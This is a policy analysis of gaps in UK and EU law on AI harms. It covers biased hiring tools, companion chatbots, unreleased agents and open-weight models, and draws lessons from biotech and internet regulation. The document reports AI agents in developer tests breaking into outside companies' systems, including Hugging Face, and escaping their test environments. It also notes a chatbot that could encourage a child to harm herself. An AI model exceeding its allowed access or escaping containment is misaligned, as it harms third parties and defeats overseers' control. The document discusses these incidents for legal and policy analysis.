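### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose 400 small British employers use the same software to shortlist applicants. It picks 20 per cent of white applicants but only 15 per cent of equally qualified black applicants, and each employer has five black applicants. A fair tool would shortlist one of the five on average, while this one shortlists 0.75. No single employer could notice the difference. Across all 400 firms, the tool shortlists about 300 of 2,000 black applicants instead of about 400, a shortfall that would almost never happen by chance. Only someone with data from many employers can detect the shortfall, and that is usually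 the developer.

British equality law nevertheless acts mainly on the employer. The Joint Committee on Human Rights points out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the UK laws that could apply to AI do so mainly when someone deploys it. This is why the committee complains that developers are too free to pass liability on. It found that deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to spot a risk or prevent harm. It thinks responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to do so.

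The small employers in this example are the least able to demand evidence from the seller, which is what employers who face liability are usually expected to do. A bank that hires thousands of people a year can demand that evidence and test the tool on its own applicants, but a firm with a dozen staff has to accept the seller's terms. Having a manager approve each shortlist doesn't help much either. The committee concluded that merely having a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful human involvement, and a manager who sees five applicants cannot spot the pattern.

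An applicant who suspects bias will also struggle to find a regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that no regulator monitors recruitment comprehensively, even in sectors that have their own regulator. The equality and privacy regulators cover every employer in the country, but only for breaches of equality or data protection law. Neither routinely inspects recruitment software.

The institute found different problems in benefits and education. A central government department runs the benefits system, so the body that uses an algorithm to pick claims to investigate also has most of the relevant expertise, and often no outside regulator oversees it directly. Education has several regulators, which the institute described as an uneven network. In England, Ofsted inspects schools, Ofqual regulates qualifications and the Office for Students regulates universities. If software wrongly flags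 a student for cheating in an online exam, where to complain depends on who set the exam, and none of the three regulators was set up to supervise the company that wrote the software.

The EU's AI Act includes all three fields in its list of high-risk uses. From December 2027, developers of new recruitment tools will have to check their training data for bias, which the 400 employers cannot do. Britain has not given anyone that job. The Act still leaves gaps, because developers of recruitment software assess their own work and older tools can stay on sale unchanged.

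Very little of this gap exists because AI is new. Rejecting people because of their race is an old harm, and the one new feature is that a fault can now start with a supplier and reach hundreds of employers at once. Parliament could deal with that by giving a regulator responsibility for recruitment and power over suppliers, without first settling any question about advanced AI.

### A companion outside the Online Safety Act

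A companion chatbot is an AI system designed to act as a friend or partner. Many people use general chatbots in the same way. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of British adults use chatbots too, and that both children and adults turn to them for companionship. Ofcom's discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) considers what companion chatbots could mean for online safety.

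Ofcom's own powers over companions are limited. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act with other kinds of service in mind. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026), the Act regulates "user-to-user services", such as social networks, and search services, and a standalone chatbot does not fit neatly into either group. Another firm, in Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, sets out the position as Ofcom has confirmed it. A chatbot is outside the Act if

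- people can only talk to the chatbot and not to other users;
- it does not search several websites or databases to produce its answers;
- it does not generate pornography.

These conditions have odd results. Suppose a companion app encourages a lonely 14-year-old to stop eating. The Act may apply if the app has a group chat or lets the chatbot search the web, but not if it has neither, even though the conversation with the child is the same.

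The same boundary affected the case against Grok. Ofcom could investigate X because X is a social network where Grok posted its pictures. But Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* reports that Ofcom admitted it lacked the power to deal with the chatbot itself. On 16 February the government announced that it would move quickly to close the loophole.

Ministers used the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament, to take a power to amend the Online Safety Act later by regulations, rather than writing chatbots into it directly. Regulations need less parliamentary time than a new Act. In the House of Lords on 18 March, Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's safety online, objected that the government's amendment did not define a chatbot and dealt explicitly only with illegal content (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing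 Bill Debate*, 2026). She also said that Ofcom has no duty to handle a family's individual complaint and that the police do not regard a chatbot as a person, so there is "no perpetrator to pursue".

On the same day, the Lords approved amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The law firm RPC, in *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, expected the government to oppose them in the Commons because ministers preferred to extend Ofcom's regime. When the bill returned to the Commons in April, the minister Sarah Jones said the new power would require general-purpose chatbots such as Grok to remove illegal intimate images proactively or face enforcement by Ofcom, according to Parallel Parliament.

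The bill became law on 29 April 2026. Lawyers' accounts don't make entirely clear what happened to the Lords' proposed crime. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists an offence of developing or making available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, but this may be the separate liability for tools that create child abuse material. Either way, the offence is limited to prohibited content, so it would not cover most of what a companion app does.

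The power to amend the Online Safety Act has not yet changed anything for users. On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use it, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). That was almost ten months after ministers promised to move quickly, and they will still have to draft regulations when the consultation ends.

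The consultation is about illegal content, so Kidron's main objection remains. The Online Safety Act also makes social networks protect children from some lawful material, such as content that promotes eating disorders. If ministers extend only the duties on illegal content, the companion in the example could go on encouraging the child. Ministers may be able to deal with this through the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which became law at about the same time. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* notes that it also gives them powers to amend the online safety rules.

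EU law applies to the companion whether or not it is a platform. The company must tell users that they are talking to a machine. The AI Act also bans systems that distort a person's behaviour by using manipulative techniques or exploiting the person's age, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. That ban might cover the 14-year-old's case, but the authority would have to show that the system manipulated the child and that significant harm was likely. The ban fits crude manipulation better than a friendly chatbot that agrees with whatever a child writes.

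The harm done by a companion chatbot has a partly new cause, because no person wrote the messages. But British law failed to cover these chatbots mainly because Parliament had defined Ofcom's remit by the features of social networks and search engines. A parent could have made the same complaint about a simple chatbot ten years ago.

### Harm from an unreleased agent

The British authorities have very little control over a developer's internal tests. The AI Security Institute takes part in them by invitation, and nobody has to report accidents to it. If an agent breaks into someone else's computer, the ordinary law applies afterwards, which was not designed for a defendant without intentions.

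English law makes it a crime to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a computer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cannot have committed this crime, because the law does not treat an agent as a person. OpenAI's staff did not order the attack, and nobody has shown that they knew it was happening. A victim could instead sue the developer for negligence, arguing that a careful company would have isolated its tests better. Courts have little precedent for such a case.

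In a July 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law, the Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, warned of "liability gaps", in which an AI system causes harm and no person or company is legally responsible. These gaps can arise because liability often depends on what somebody knew or intended, and because it may be impossible to trace the harm through an opaque system and several suppliers to one party's mistake. The Commission did not recommend a reform, but the options it raised included giving some AI systems legal personality, as the law does with companies, so that a victim could sue the system itself.

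Giving the agent legal personality would not help Hugging Face much. An agent has no money, so Hugging Face could recover damages from it only if the developer had to fund or insure it, and Parliament could instead make the developer pay directly. Personality might also protect developers, who could argue that the agent was responsible. Strict liability for the developer, like that of a dangerous animal's owner, looks simpler.

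US courts may give an answer sooner. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face broke California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

### What the AI Act exempts

The EU has rules for developers and an office to enforce them, but Article 2 of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) excludes much of what happens inside a laboratory. Article 2(6) exempts AI built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The research must still comply with other EU law, and the second exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

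The EU legislators wanted to protect scientific freedom and avoid regulating prototypes. That makes less sense for an agent that can do damage from inside the laboratory than it did when the danger of a prototype was that somebody might sell it too early. The wording on real-world testing does not obviously solve the problem, because it seems to describe trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had meant its agents to stay inside.

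Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that a developer can put a system "into service" before any customer sees it. The Act's definition of the term includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Under the preamble, when a company builds its own general-purpose model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. A developer whose staff in the EU use a new model for their daily work might therefore have to comply, even if it never sells the model. This matters for the most capable systems. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023.

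Pistillo reads the two exemptions narrowly. On this reading, Article 2(8) covers only the period before any use, inside or outside the company, and Article 2(6) covers only AI that a developer has both built and used for scientific research. The Act's preamble separates scientific research from research aimed at products, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo therefore borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which gives special treatment to scientific work on small quantities under controlled conditions.

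By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study misbehaviour would be exempt, but a system that a company uses to improve its next commercial model would not. Pistillo admits that the analogy is uncertain. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and a general discovery about training may end up in a product.

Even if Pistillo is right, the July attack is a difficult case for the AI Office. The agents were taking a test, which is among the activities Article 2(8) most clearly exempts, and the model mainly responsible was an unreleased prototype. The Office would have a stronger argument if OpenAI's staff in the EU were already using that model for other work.

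Another exemption, in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, covers AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public body or a private company. Recital 24 in the preamble explains that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law governs military operations. So if a company built a hacking agent solely for one country's intelligence service, and the agent escaped into a hospital network, the Act would not apply, however badly the company had tested the agent.

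The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so a system that police also use for ordinary investigations is not exempt. But the boundary between national security and public security is hard to draw in practice, according to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, and governments have an interest in counting more uses as national security. Member states kept the exemption because they did not want the EU to regulate their armed forces and intelligence services, and whether the risk is new had nothing to do with it.

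### The Commission's inquiries

At the end of July, days after OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during security tests. The European Commission was talking to both companies by 31 July, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

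OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over some documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said on 9 October that the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Virkkunen also met the Act's scientific panel that week. Euronews reported that its experts were worried about poor security at leading laboratories and thought many incidents might go unreported.

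Lawyers dispute whether the Commission has any authority here. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had never imagined agents escaping during a test. He considers it a stretch to describe an escape as putting the agent into service. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, replied that the Office will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, which relays both arguments, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

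The comparison with a virus is a good argument for changing the law, but Scannell's reading of the existing text is more convincing. Article 2(8) depends on whether the developer has marketed the model or put it into service. It does not mention effects, and losing control of a product does not count as putting it into service.

The Commission has a stronger argument. As Pistillo notes, developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout a model's life, including development. If a model that took part in a break-in was already on sale in the EU, or was a version of one that was, the Office could treat the failed test as evidence that the developer had assessed its risks badly. This argument might work against Anthropic, depending on which Claude models were involved, but it fits OpenAI's unreleased prototype less well. People familiar with the matter have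 described a similar theory to Bloomberg, in which the incidents would count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies. Neither company has been found in breach. A fine for the July incidents would also raise a question of timing, because the developers' duties already applied that month but the Commission did not yet have the power to penalise them.

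If the decision went against the Commission, the EU would be little better able than Britain to deal with harm during testing. The AI Office could still act if the developer later sold the model, but until then the people at risk would depend on the developer's own precautions.

### A model published abroad

Suppose a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model. A British start-up adapts it to answer patients' questions, and a clinic buys the result. A criminal downloads the original model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack the clinic.

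British law has almost no power over a foreign company that makes an AI model, though it can reach the clinics and start-ups that use the model, and criminals if the police find them. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee singled out Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt. It expects them to spread so quickly that systems built abroad could become embedded across the British economy.

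The start-up therefore has a more extreme version of the 400 employers' problem. It did not choose the training data and probably has no contract with the developer. If the model has a hidden fault, the start-up bears the cost, even though the developer, not the start-up, had a practical way to find it.

The AI Act applies to foreign developers that place models on the EU market. But the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that developers of open models are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer with no staff or assets in the EU may also ignore a demand or a fine, as many of the small overseas websites fined by Ofcom have done. The AI Office can threaten to keep a company's other products out of the EU, which gives it some influence over a large firm that wants European customers but very little over a research group that gives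 its model away.

Legislators could write either of two rules for this case, but both would leave gaps. A duty to test a model before publishing it comes early enough to prevent the harm, but binds only developers who respect the authority that imposes it. A duty on the firms and websites that distribute the model binds businesses that regulators can reach, but doesn't affect copies that people already have. The clinic would benefit from the second rule, because its supplier is a British company that a regulator could find. Neither rule adds much protection against the criminal once the model is public.

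### Harm that breaks no law

Some of the harms people fear most from AI would happen without anybody breaking the law. A chatbot might give thousands of voters a confident but mistaken account of a candidate's policies. A companion app might leave its users a little more isolated each month. Nobody would have lied in either case, and no single conversation would have done much damage.

Britain's Online Safety Act makes it a crime to send a message that the sender knows to be false, with the intention of causing non-trivial harm. This applies whether the sender writes the message or uses AI to write it. But the offence does not cover a company whose chatbot gives false information by mistake, or a user who repeats it in good faith, because neither intends to cause harm. In 2022 ministers dropped plans to make platforms deal with material that is lawful but harmful to adults, after critics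 objected that this would restrict free speech.

The EU goes somewhat further. According to the European Commission, the Act's transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes are meant to reduce misinformation and manipulation as well as fraud. Developers of the most capable models must also consider harmful manipulation of large groups as a systemic risk. Under the transparency rules, people learn that a machine produced a message, but the message can still be false. The rules also do nothing about dependence, since most people who rely on a companion app already know they are talking to a machine.

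These harms are hard to regulate for two reasons that have nothing to do with AI being new. First, they are hard to prove. A researcher who wants to know whether AI companions make people lonelier has to separate the app's effect from the loneliness that led people to install it, and researchers have not settled the equivalent question about social media. Second, a free society lets people hold mistaken opinions and spend their time as they like. A government that regulated every lawful conversation that might do some harm would cause other harms.

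Legislators therefore left part of this apparent gap on purpose. That choice is easier to defend for adults than for children, whom the law already protects from some of their own decisions. It is also easier to defend for a single mistake than for a product designed to keep people talking. Studies such as Ofcom's can at least show whether dependence is common enough to need a rule.

### The committee's ten gaps

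The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Comparing them with EU law shows which ones the EU has already closed.

| Gap in the British framework | Position under EU law |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Partly closed: the code names four systemic risks, but developers set their own limits |
| No legal right of access to models | Closed for general-purpose models since August 2026 |
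| No independent check on safety claims | Partly closed: the AI Office can evaluate a model but need not |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Disputed |
| No requirement for evidence of safety before release | Partly closed: developers must assess systemic risks, but nobody has to approve the release |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Closed for models with systemic risk |
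| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Closed, although the power comes too late for downloaded copies |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Largely open |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Largely open, apart from product liability |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Largely closed: EU law protects people who report breaches, and the AI Office has a reporting tool |

Parliament could close several of these gaps by passing rules like the EU's. Britain lacks a right of access, a duty to report incidents and a power to stop a release because ministers chose voluntary arrangements, though nothing about the technology prevented them from legislating.

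EU legislators could close most of the remaining gaps by better drafting. They could extend the Act to dangerous tests by amending Article 2, and they could revive the liability directive, which the Commission withdrew for lack of agreement. Only irreversible release is hard to solve this way.

The committee's list concentrates on the most capable models, so it gives less coverage to the job applicant or the lonely teenager. The Joint Committee on Human Rights covered such people in more detail. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

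### Novelty and badly drawn remits

| Case | UK cover | EU cover | How the risk is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | Equality and data protection law bind the employer, but no regulator monitors recruitment | Duties on the developer and employer from December 2027 | Position and scale |
| Companion chatbot | Often outside the Online Safety Act; ministers are consulting on illegal content | Disclosure, and a ban on harmful manipulation | Partly cause |
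| Unreleased agent | Voluntary testing beforehand, uncertain liability afterwards | Disputed because of the testing exemption | Cause and position |
| Open-weight model from abroad | Users and firms that build on it, but rarely the developer | Duties on the developer that are hard to enforce, and no effective recall | Position |
| Gradual or lawful harm | Very little for adults | Labels, and a duty to consider large-scale manipulation | Mainly scale |

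A legislature could largely close the gap for the CV-screening tool by rewriting a regulator's remit. The same is true of the companion chatbot, at least for illegal content and material that the law already keeps from children. In both cases, people who say that AI's risks are old are right about the harm, but existing regulators cannot deal with it because Parliament never made it part of their remit.

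Wider regulatory powers would close only part of the gap for the unreleased agent. Parliament could give a regulator power over how developers isolate their tests, and the EU could narrow its exemption. But if the agent escaped, a court would still have to decide who was to blame for an act that nobody intended. The Law Commission identified this difficulty, which comes from the technology. Legislators could avoid it by making developers liable without fault, so it is a stronger reason for a new liability rule than for a new regulator.

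Open-weight models are the hardest case to fix by changing regulators' remits. British and European authorities have always struggled to act against companies abroad, and nobody can recall a model once it is published. If a model is dangerous enough to justify stopping it, an authority has to act before publication, in the country where the developer works.

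## What earlier disputes over new technologies show

Governments have dealt before with products that nobody can recall once they are released. An engineered microbe, plant or fish may breed outside the laboratory, and in the 1980s lawmakers had to decide whether that called for new law. The United States left regulation to existing agencies under existing statutes. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, wrote a law covering any organism whose genes had been altered by certain techniques. Both approaches have been in use for more than 35 years, long enough for their faults to appear.

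### Existing agencies for engineered organisms

The White House set out the American policy on 26 June 1986 in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*. Since 1984, a working group of officials had been considering whether laws written for conventionally bred products were adequate for genetically engineered ones. They concluded that the laws were mostly adequate, though some microbes needed extra requirements under existing statutes. They also reasoned that existing laws could protect the public and give industry certainty sooner than new ones. The officials saw no workable single statute, because genetic engineering could produce medicines, foods, pesticides and many other products that different agencies already regulated.

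A product's use therefore decided which agency reviewed it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture reviewed plants and animals, and the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed microbial pesticides. Where a product concerned more than one agency, the framework named a lead agency. A committee of senior officials was to keep definitions and scientific standards consistent. British ministers planned a similar system for AI in 2023 but never finished it.

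The arrangement suited new ways of making familiar products. The FDA already required manufacturers to prove that a vaccine was safe and effective. It would check a hepatitis B vaccine grown in engineered yeast for yeast contaminants, and one made from infected patients' blood plasma for different contaminants. The agency said it would judge products, not processes, but it still expected new applications for most products made by genetic engineering, because a new process could change the product.

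Existing laws suited research less well. Fogleman (1987) objected in *Regulating Science* that they "were designed to regulate technological end products, not scientific research". Institutions that took federal research money had to follow safety guidelines. Companies that paid for their own contained experiments could ask officials to review them, but mostly did not have to. Today's AI developers let the AI Security Institute examine unreleased models on a similarly voluntary basis.

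American officials also had to define the technique. To decide which microbes needed review, the committee had to define a category of organisms deliberately made from the genes of different genera, then exempt combinations it thought harmless. The Department of Agriculture's remit covered engineered organisms that contained genetic material from a plant pest. In 2011 it decided that it had no power over a weedkiller-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass from Scotts, because the developers had used no such material. The same grass would have needed a permit if it had contained pest DNA.

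### The salmon that was a drug

The framework's hardest test was AquaBounty's AquAdvantage, an Atlantic salmon with added DNA from a Chinook salmon and an ocean pout. It reaches full size in about half the usual time. No American statute dealt specifically with engineered animals. The FDA treated the inserted DNA as an animal drug because the law defines drugs to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body" of an animal.

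| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1989 | AquaBounty develops the salmon |
| 1995 | The FDA begins its review |
| January 2009 | The FDA publishes final guidance explaining why inserted DNA can be a drug |
| 19 November 2015 | The FDA approves the salmon |
| 2016 | The FDA blocks imports of the salmon, and opponents sue |
| 26 April 2018 | The FDA approves a fish farm in Indiana, but the import block remains |
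| 8 March 2019 | The FDA lifts the block |
| 19 December 2019 | A federal court confirms that the FDA can regulate the salmon as a drug |
| 5 November 2020 | The same court orders the FDA to redo part of its environmental analysis |

The two earliest dates come from SynBioBeta, a trade publication, and the date for lifting the block comes from Nichols (2019), *FDA Lifts Import Alert on AquAdvantage Salmon*. In its *AquAdvantage Salmon Approval Letter and Appendix* (2015), the FDA approved a "construct", the stretch of added DNA, rather than a fish.

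The opponents, a coalition of environmental and fishing groups, argued that the FDA had no power to regulate engineered animals. In *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. Hahn* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed. The judge found it odd that people worried about engineered animals wanted to remove the only agency regulating them, which would have created a "regulatory void". The old category therefore held, but the ruling came 33 years after the White House promised industry certainty.

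Drug law also gave the FDA control before the fish were sold. AquaBounty had to keep them in tanks on land, make them sterile and accept inspections. But drug law mainly covers the health of treated animals and the people who eat them, while opponents were worried about wild salmon. The FDA argued in court that drug law required it to ignore its own environmental findings when deciding whether to approve a product.

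The judge rejected that argument in *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2020). The FDA had itself divided the risk into the chance that engineered salmon would establish themselves in the wild and the chance of harm if they did. It carefully studied whether the fish would escape, survive, mix with wild salmon and found a lasting population, and thought this very unlikely. But it never properly worked out what would then happen to the wild fish. The judge thought the omission serious because the company was likely to open more farms, and each would add to the chance of an escape. The FDA appealed, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Appeals Order Rejecting GE Salmon Approval* (2021).

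The length of the review is weaker evidence against the American approach than it seems, because a review under a purpose-built law might have taken as long for the first engineered animal intended for food. The legal argument is more instructive. An agency that applies an old statute to a new product gets the statute's powers, but it is also limited to the harms the statute covers. Ofcom could have the same problem with companion chatbots if ministers extend only its duties on illegal content.

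### A law about the technique

The European approach began with *Council Directive 90/220/EEC*, which national governments adopted in the Council of the European Communities on 23 April 1990. It defined a genetically modified organism as one whose genes had been changed in a way that "does not occur naturally" through mating or recombination. Its annexes listed the techniques that counted as genetic modification, and the directive exempted certain older techniques with a long safety record.

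Ministers gave reasons that supporters of AI laws would recognise. They argued that living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, that the effects may be irreversible, and that different national rules would obstruct trade. The trade concern gave the Community its legal power to act, as it later did for the AI Act. An OECD expert report, quoted in the American framework, had concluded that there was "no scientific basis for specific legislation" on the technique. The Community still legislated, although several of its governments belonged to the OECD.

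Anyone who wanted to release such an organism had to send the national authority a technical file with a risk assessment and wait for written consent. The authority normally had 90 days to reply. These rules applied to outdoor experiments as well as products, and a companion directive covered laboratory work on modified microbes. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts most development and testing.

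For a product, the other member states then had 60 days to object. If one did and the authorities could not agree, the Commission had to decide under a special procedure. The directive's marketing rules would not apply to products for which sectoral laws already required a similar environmental assessment. The Commission looked for such laws and reported in May 1991 that there were none, according to CORDIS's *Genetically modified organisms*.

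The procedure for objections turned approvals into political disputes. The EU approved no new modified crops or foods between late 1998 and 2004, while several governments insisted on stricter rules. In January 2000 the Commission cited "growing public concerns" when it backed a tougher replacement directive, which followed in 2001; its statement appears in the European Parliament's *Genetically modified organisms GMOs* (2000). The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel found in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the growing of crops it had approved.

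The choice of legal trigger was only partly to blame for this. "Mad cow disease" had just destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulators, and the objection procedure would have let governments object under almost any definition. Still, by singling out the technique, lawmakers signalled to the public that it was the thing to worry about.

### Gene editing

The definition later caused trouble. Breeders have long used radiation or chemicals to create mutations and then looked for useful ones, a practice the 2001 directive exempted. Newer methods of *gene editing* change the DNA at a chosen place. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that methods developed mainly since 2001 could not share the exemption. An edited plant therefore needed full authorisation, while an identical plant found by irradiating thousands of seeds did not.

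Inspectors could not enforce the difference in some cases, because no laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from one that acquired the same mutation by chance, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). The preamble also cites a 2021 Commission study that concluded the old rules were "not fit for the purpose" of regulating some of these plants.

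The new regulation sorts edited plants into two categories. Plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as conventional once an authority has checked them. All others stay under the old rules. EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026) describes this as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetics, "not how they were made".

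The shift is incomplete. An edited plant that tolerates weedkiller stays under the old rules however small the change, because legislators feared that careless use would breed resistant weeds and lead to heavier spraying. The old rules also cover edited plants that produce a known insecticide, which might harm pollinators too, and plants with genes from species they could not breed with. Seed in the lighter category must still carry a label, and organic farmers may not use it. Edited microbes and farm animals, including salmon, remain under the old rules as well. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that there is still no separate pathway for them.

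Some critics think it goes too far. Robinson and Antoniou (2026), in *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, argue that the criteria for the lighter category are inadequate on their own. Robinson is co-director of GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food, but the objection is worth testing because the size and number of changes in a plant's DNA are only a proxy for their effects.

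Under the European Commission's timetable, the new rules will apply from 17 July 2028, almost ten years after the court's ruling. Until then, edited plants will still be regulated under law that the Commission declared unfit in 2021. The United States has also had to revise its approach, and the White House's *Update to the Coordinated Framework* provides for future reviews. But American agencies could change much of their policy without new legislation.

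### The law of the horse

The internet provoked a similar dispute among American lawyers. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, argued in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996) that internet law should not be a subject. Courts had decided many cases about horses, including disputes over sales, kicks, racing licences and careless vets. A course that gathered these cases, he argued, would be shallow and miss the general principles of contract, property and tort that explained them. He also doubted that lawmakers understood computers well enough to write special rules. He wanted them to make general rules clearer, create property rights where there were none and make bargaining easier.

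Some of what followed supported Easterbrook's view. In the same year, he wrote a judgment that applied ordinary contract law to licence terms packed inside a box of software. Existing law worked less well for libel. In 1995 a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts because it screened them, so a company that tried to remove abuse faced more liability than one that did nothing. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, a special rule that largely protects online services from liability for what their users post.

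Lawrence Lessig, then a professor at Harvard, replied to Easterbrook in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). Lessig argued that four things regulate what people do: law, social norms, prices, and "architecture", meaning how the physical or digital world is built. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but the operator of a 1990s website could not. The difference lay in the software, which people had written and could rewrite, so a government could regulate behaviour indirectly by requiring them to change it.

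This is a better argument for AI rules than any list of unusual harms. X restricted Grok in January 2026 by changing the code, which stopped more sexualised images than the police could have. But governments have much less power over open code, as Lessig recognised, because users can remove whatever the government requires, and the same is true of open-weight models.

### Three ways to sort the problems

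In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), the American law professor Ryan Calo proposed a test for when a technology deserves special treatment. He called a technology exceptional if bringing it into ordinary use requires systematic change to the law or legal institutions, either to keep the existing balance of values or to replace it. Neither the physics of the technology nor public excitement about it matters under this test. Calo thought robots would probably meet it, partly because they can behave in ways their makers did not expect, and courts rely on foresight and intention when they assign blame.

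Voice-cloning fraud does not pass Calo's test. Britain's rule that banks must reimburse victims restored much of the old balance, and it applies to human impostors too. OpenAI's agents come closer to passing, because the usual ways of finding a culpable person fail. But a legislature could respond by making developers liable even when they are not at fault, as the law has long done with owners of dangerous animals. Lawyers could disagree about whether that would be systematic change or ordinary law, and Calo's test does not settle the question.

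In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that follow technical change into four types, and a single technology can cause all of them at once.

| Problem | Example from AI |
|---|---|
| People can do something new that lawmakers may want to ban, restrict or encourage | Making a realistic intimate image of a stranger in seconds |
| Nobody is sure how an existing rule applies | Whether an agent's escape from a test counts as putting a model "into service" under the AI Act |
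| A rule covers too much or too little, because its authors did not foresee the new conduct | The Online Safety Act may cover a companion chatbot that searches the web but not one that doesn't |
| A rule's original justification no longer holds | Licensing human drivers when software does the driving |

Each of the four types of problem on Bennett Moses's list needs a different remedy. A court or a regulator's guidance can clear up uncertainty, while a rule with the wrong boundary usually needs an amendment. Only the first type clearly calls for a new offence or duty. The list is therefore more useful to a legislator than the word "new", and none of the four types depends on whether AI as a whole is exceptional.

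In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard distinguish uncertainty about how existing law applies, about whether it still serves its purpose, and about which institution should decide. The European dispute over the July attack on Hugging Face involves all three. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's exemption for testing covers the incident. Even if it does, legislators may not want it to. The Commission, the courts and the legislature could each try to settle the matter.

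Crootof and Ard also ask lawmakers to choose openly between a permissive and a precautionary approach, because the choice decides who suffers from mistakes. If regulators wait for evidence, the losses fall on people the technology harms in the meantime, whereas requiring proof of safety first shifts them to developers and people who would have benefited. Much of the loss from European caution over modified crops fell on farmers and plant breeders. Had the American salmon escaped and bred, people who fish for wild salmon would have suffered because the FDA's analysis was unfinished.

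### Revolutionary to investors, ordinary to regulators

In *The Novelty Trap* (2004), the Oxford anthropologist Steve Rayner described how promoters change their account of a new technology. They first present it as revolutionary, to attract investors and win patents. When the public or regulators worry about new risks, the same people say it only extends what everyone has done for years. Rayner thought this shift made it hard for institutions to learn, because it damages trust and each side ends up defending a slogan.

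In a single sentence, the 1986 framework calls genetic engineering "an extension of traditional manipulations" and promises "exciting innovation". That need not be dishonest, since a more precise version of an old method can be valuable without being more dangerous. In evidence on AI, Narayan similarly described a significant advance in capability that was at heart "not novel". Such claims are more credible when the speaker can say which features are new and why they do not affect the risk.

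Frontier AI developers do not fit Rayner's pattern neatly. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the 2023 paper that told governments these models posed new dangers and needed new rules. A company might say so because it believes it, because a reputation for dangerous power impresses investors, or because it can afford to comply with rules that smaller rivals cannot. Outsiders have little way to tell these motives apart. Rayner's trap is therefore a reason to discount promoters' claims that a technology is or isn't new, but it is not evidence about the size of the risk.

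### One product with many uses

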